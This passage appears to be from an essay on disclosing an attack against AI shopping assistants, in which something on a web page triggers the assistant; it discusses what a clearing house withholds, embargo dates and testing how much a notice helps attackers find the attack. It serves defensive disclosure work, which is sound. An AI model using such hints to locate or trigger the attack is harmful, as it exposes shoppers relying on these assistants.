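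The clearing house can't write a confirmation line that convinces users the attack is real without also convincing attackers. Naming the laboratories gives sceptical journalists someone to call, and a cryptographic commitment to the full report would let readers check later that nobody had changed it.

Describing what is withheld can also reveal part of the method. If an announcement included the sentence "We are withholding the trigger and the prompts," attackers would learn from the word "trigger" that something specific on the page sets off the attack, which would narrow their search considerably.

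The last line sets an end date for the secrecy, which stops the developers from delaying for months. It also gives existing attackers a reason to hurry, but with only three weeks left they probably wouldn't have waited long. The clearing house should say in advance what would change the date. If someone starts using the attack, there is little reason to keep the type of weakness secret, and developers who haven't received the details need them immediately.

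The clearing house can test a notice before publishing it. It could show one group of trusted testers the draft, tell another group only that shopping assistants have a flaw, and time how long each takes to find the attack. AI models could do some of this testing cheaply, provided that nobody else could read their logs. If the first group took two days on average and the second took 20, the draft would let attackers find the attack about ten times as fast as a bare announcement would. The clearing house should then rewrite it.
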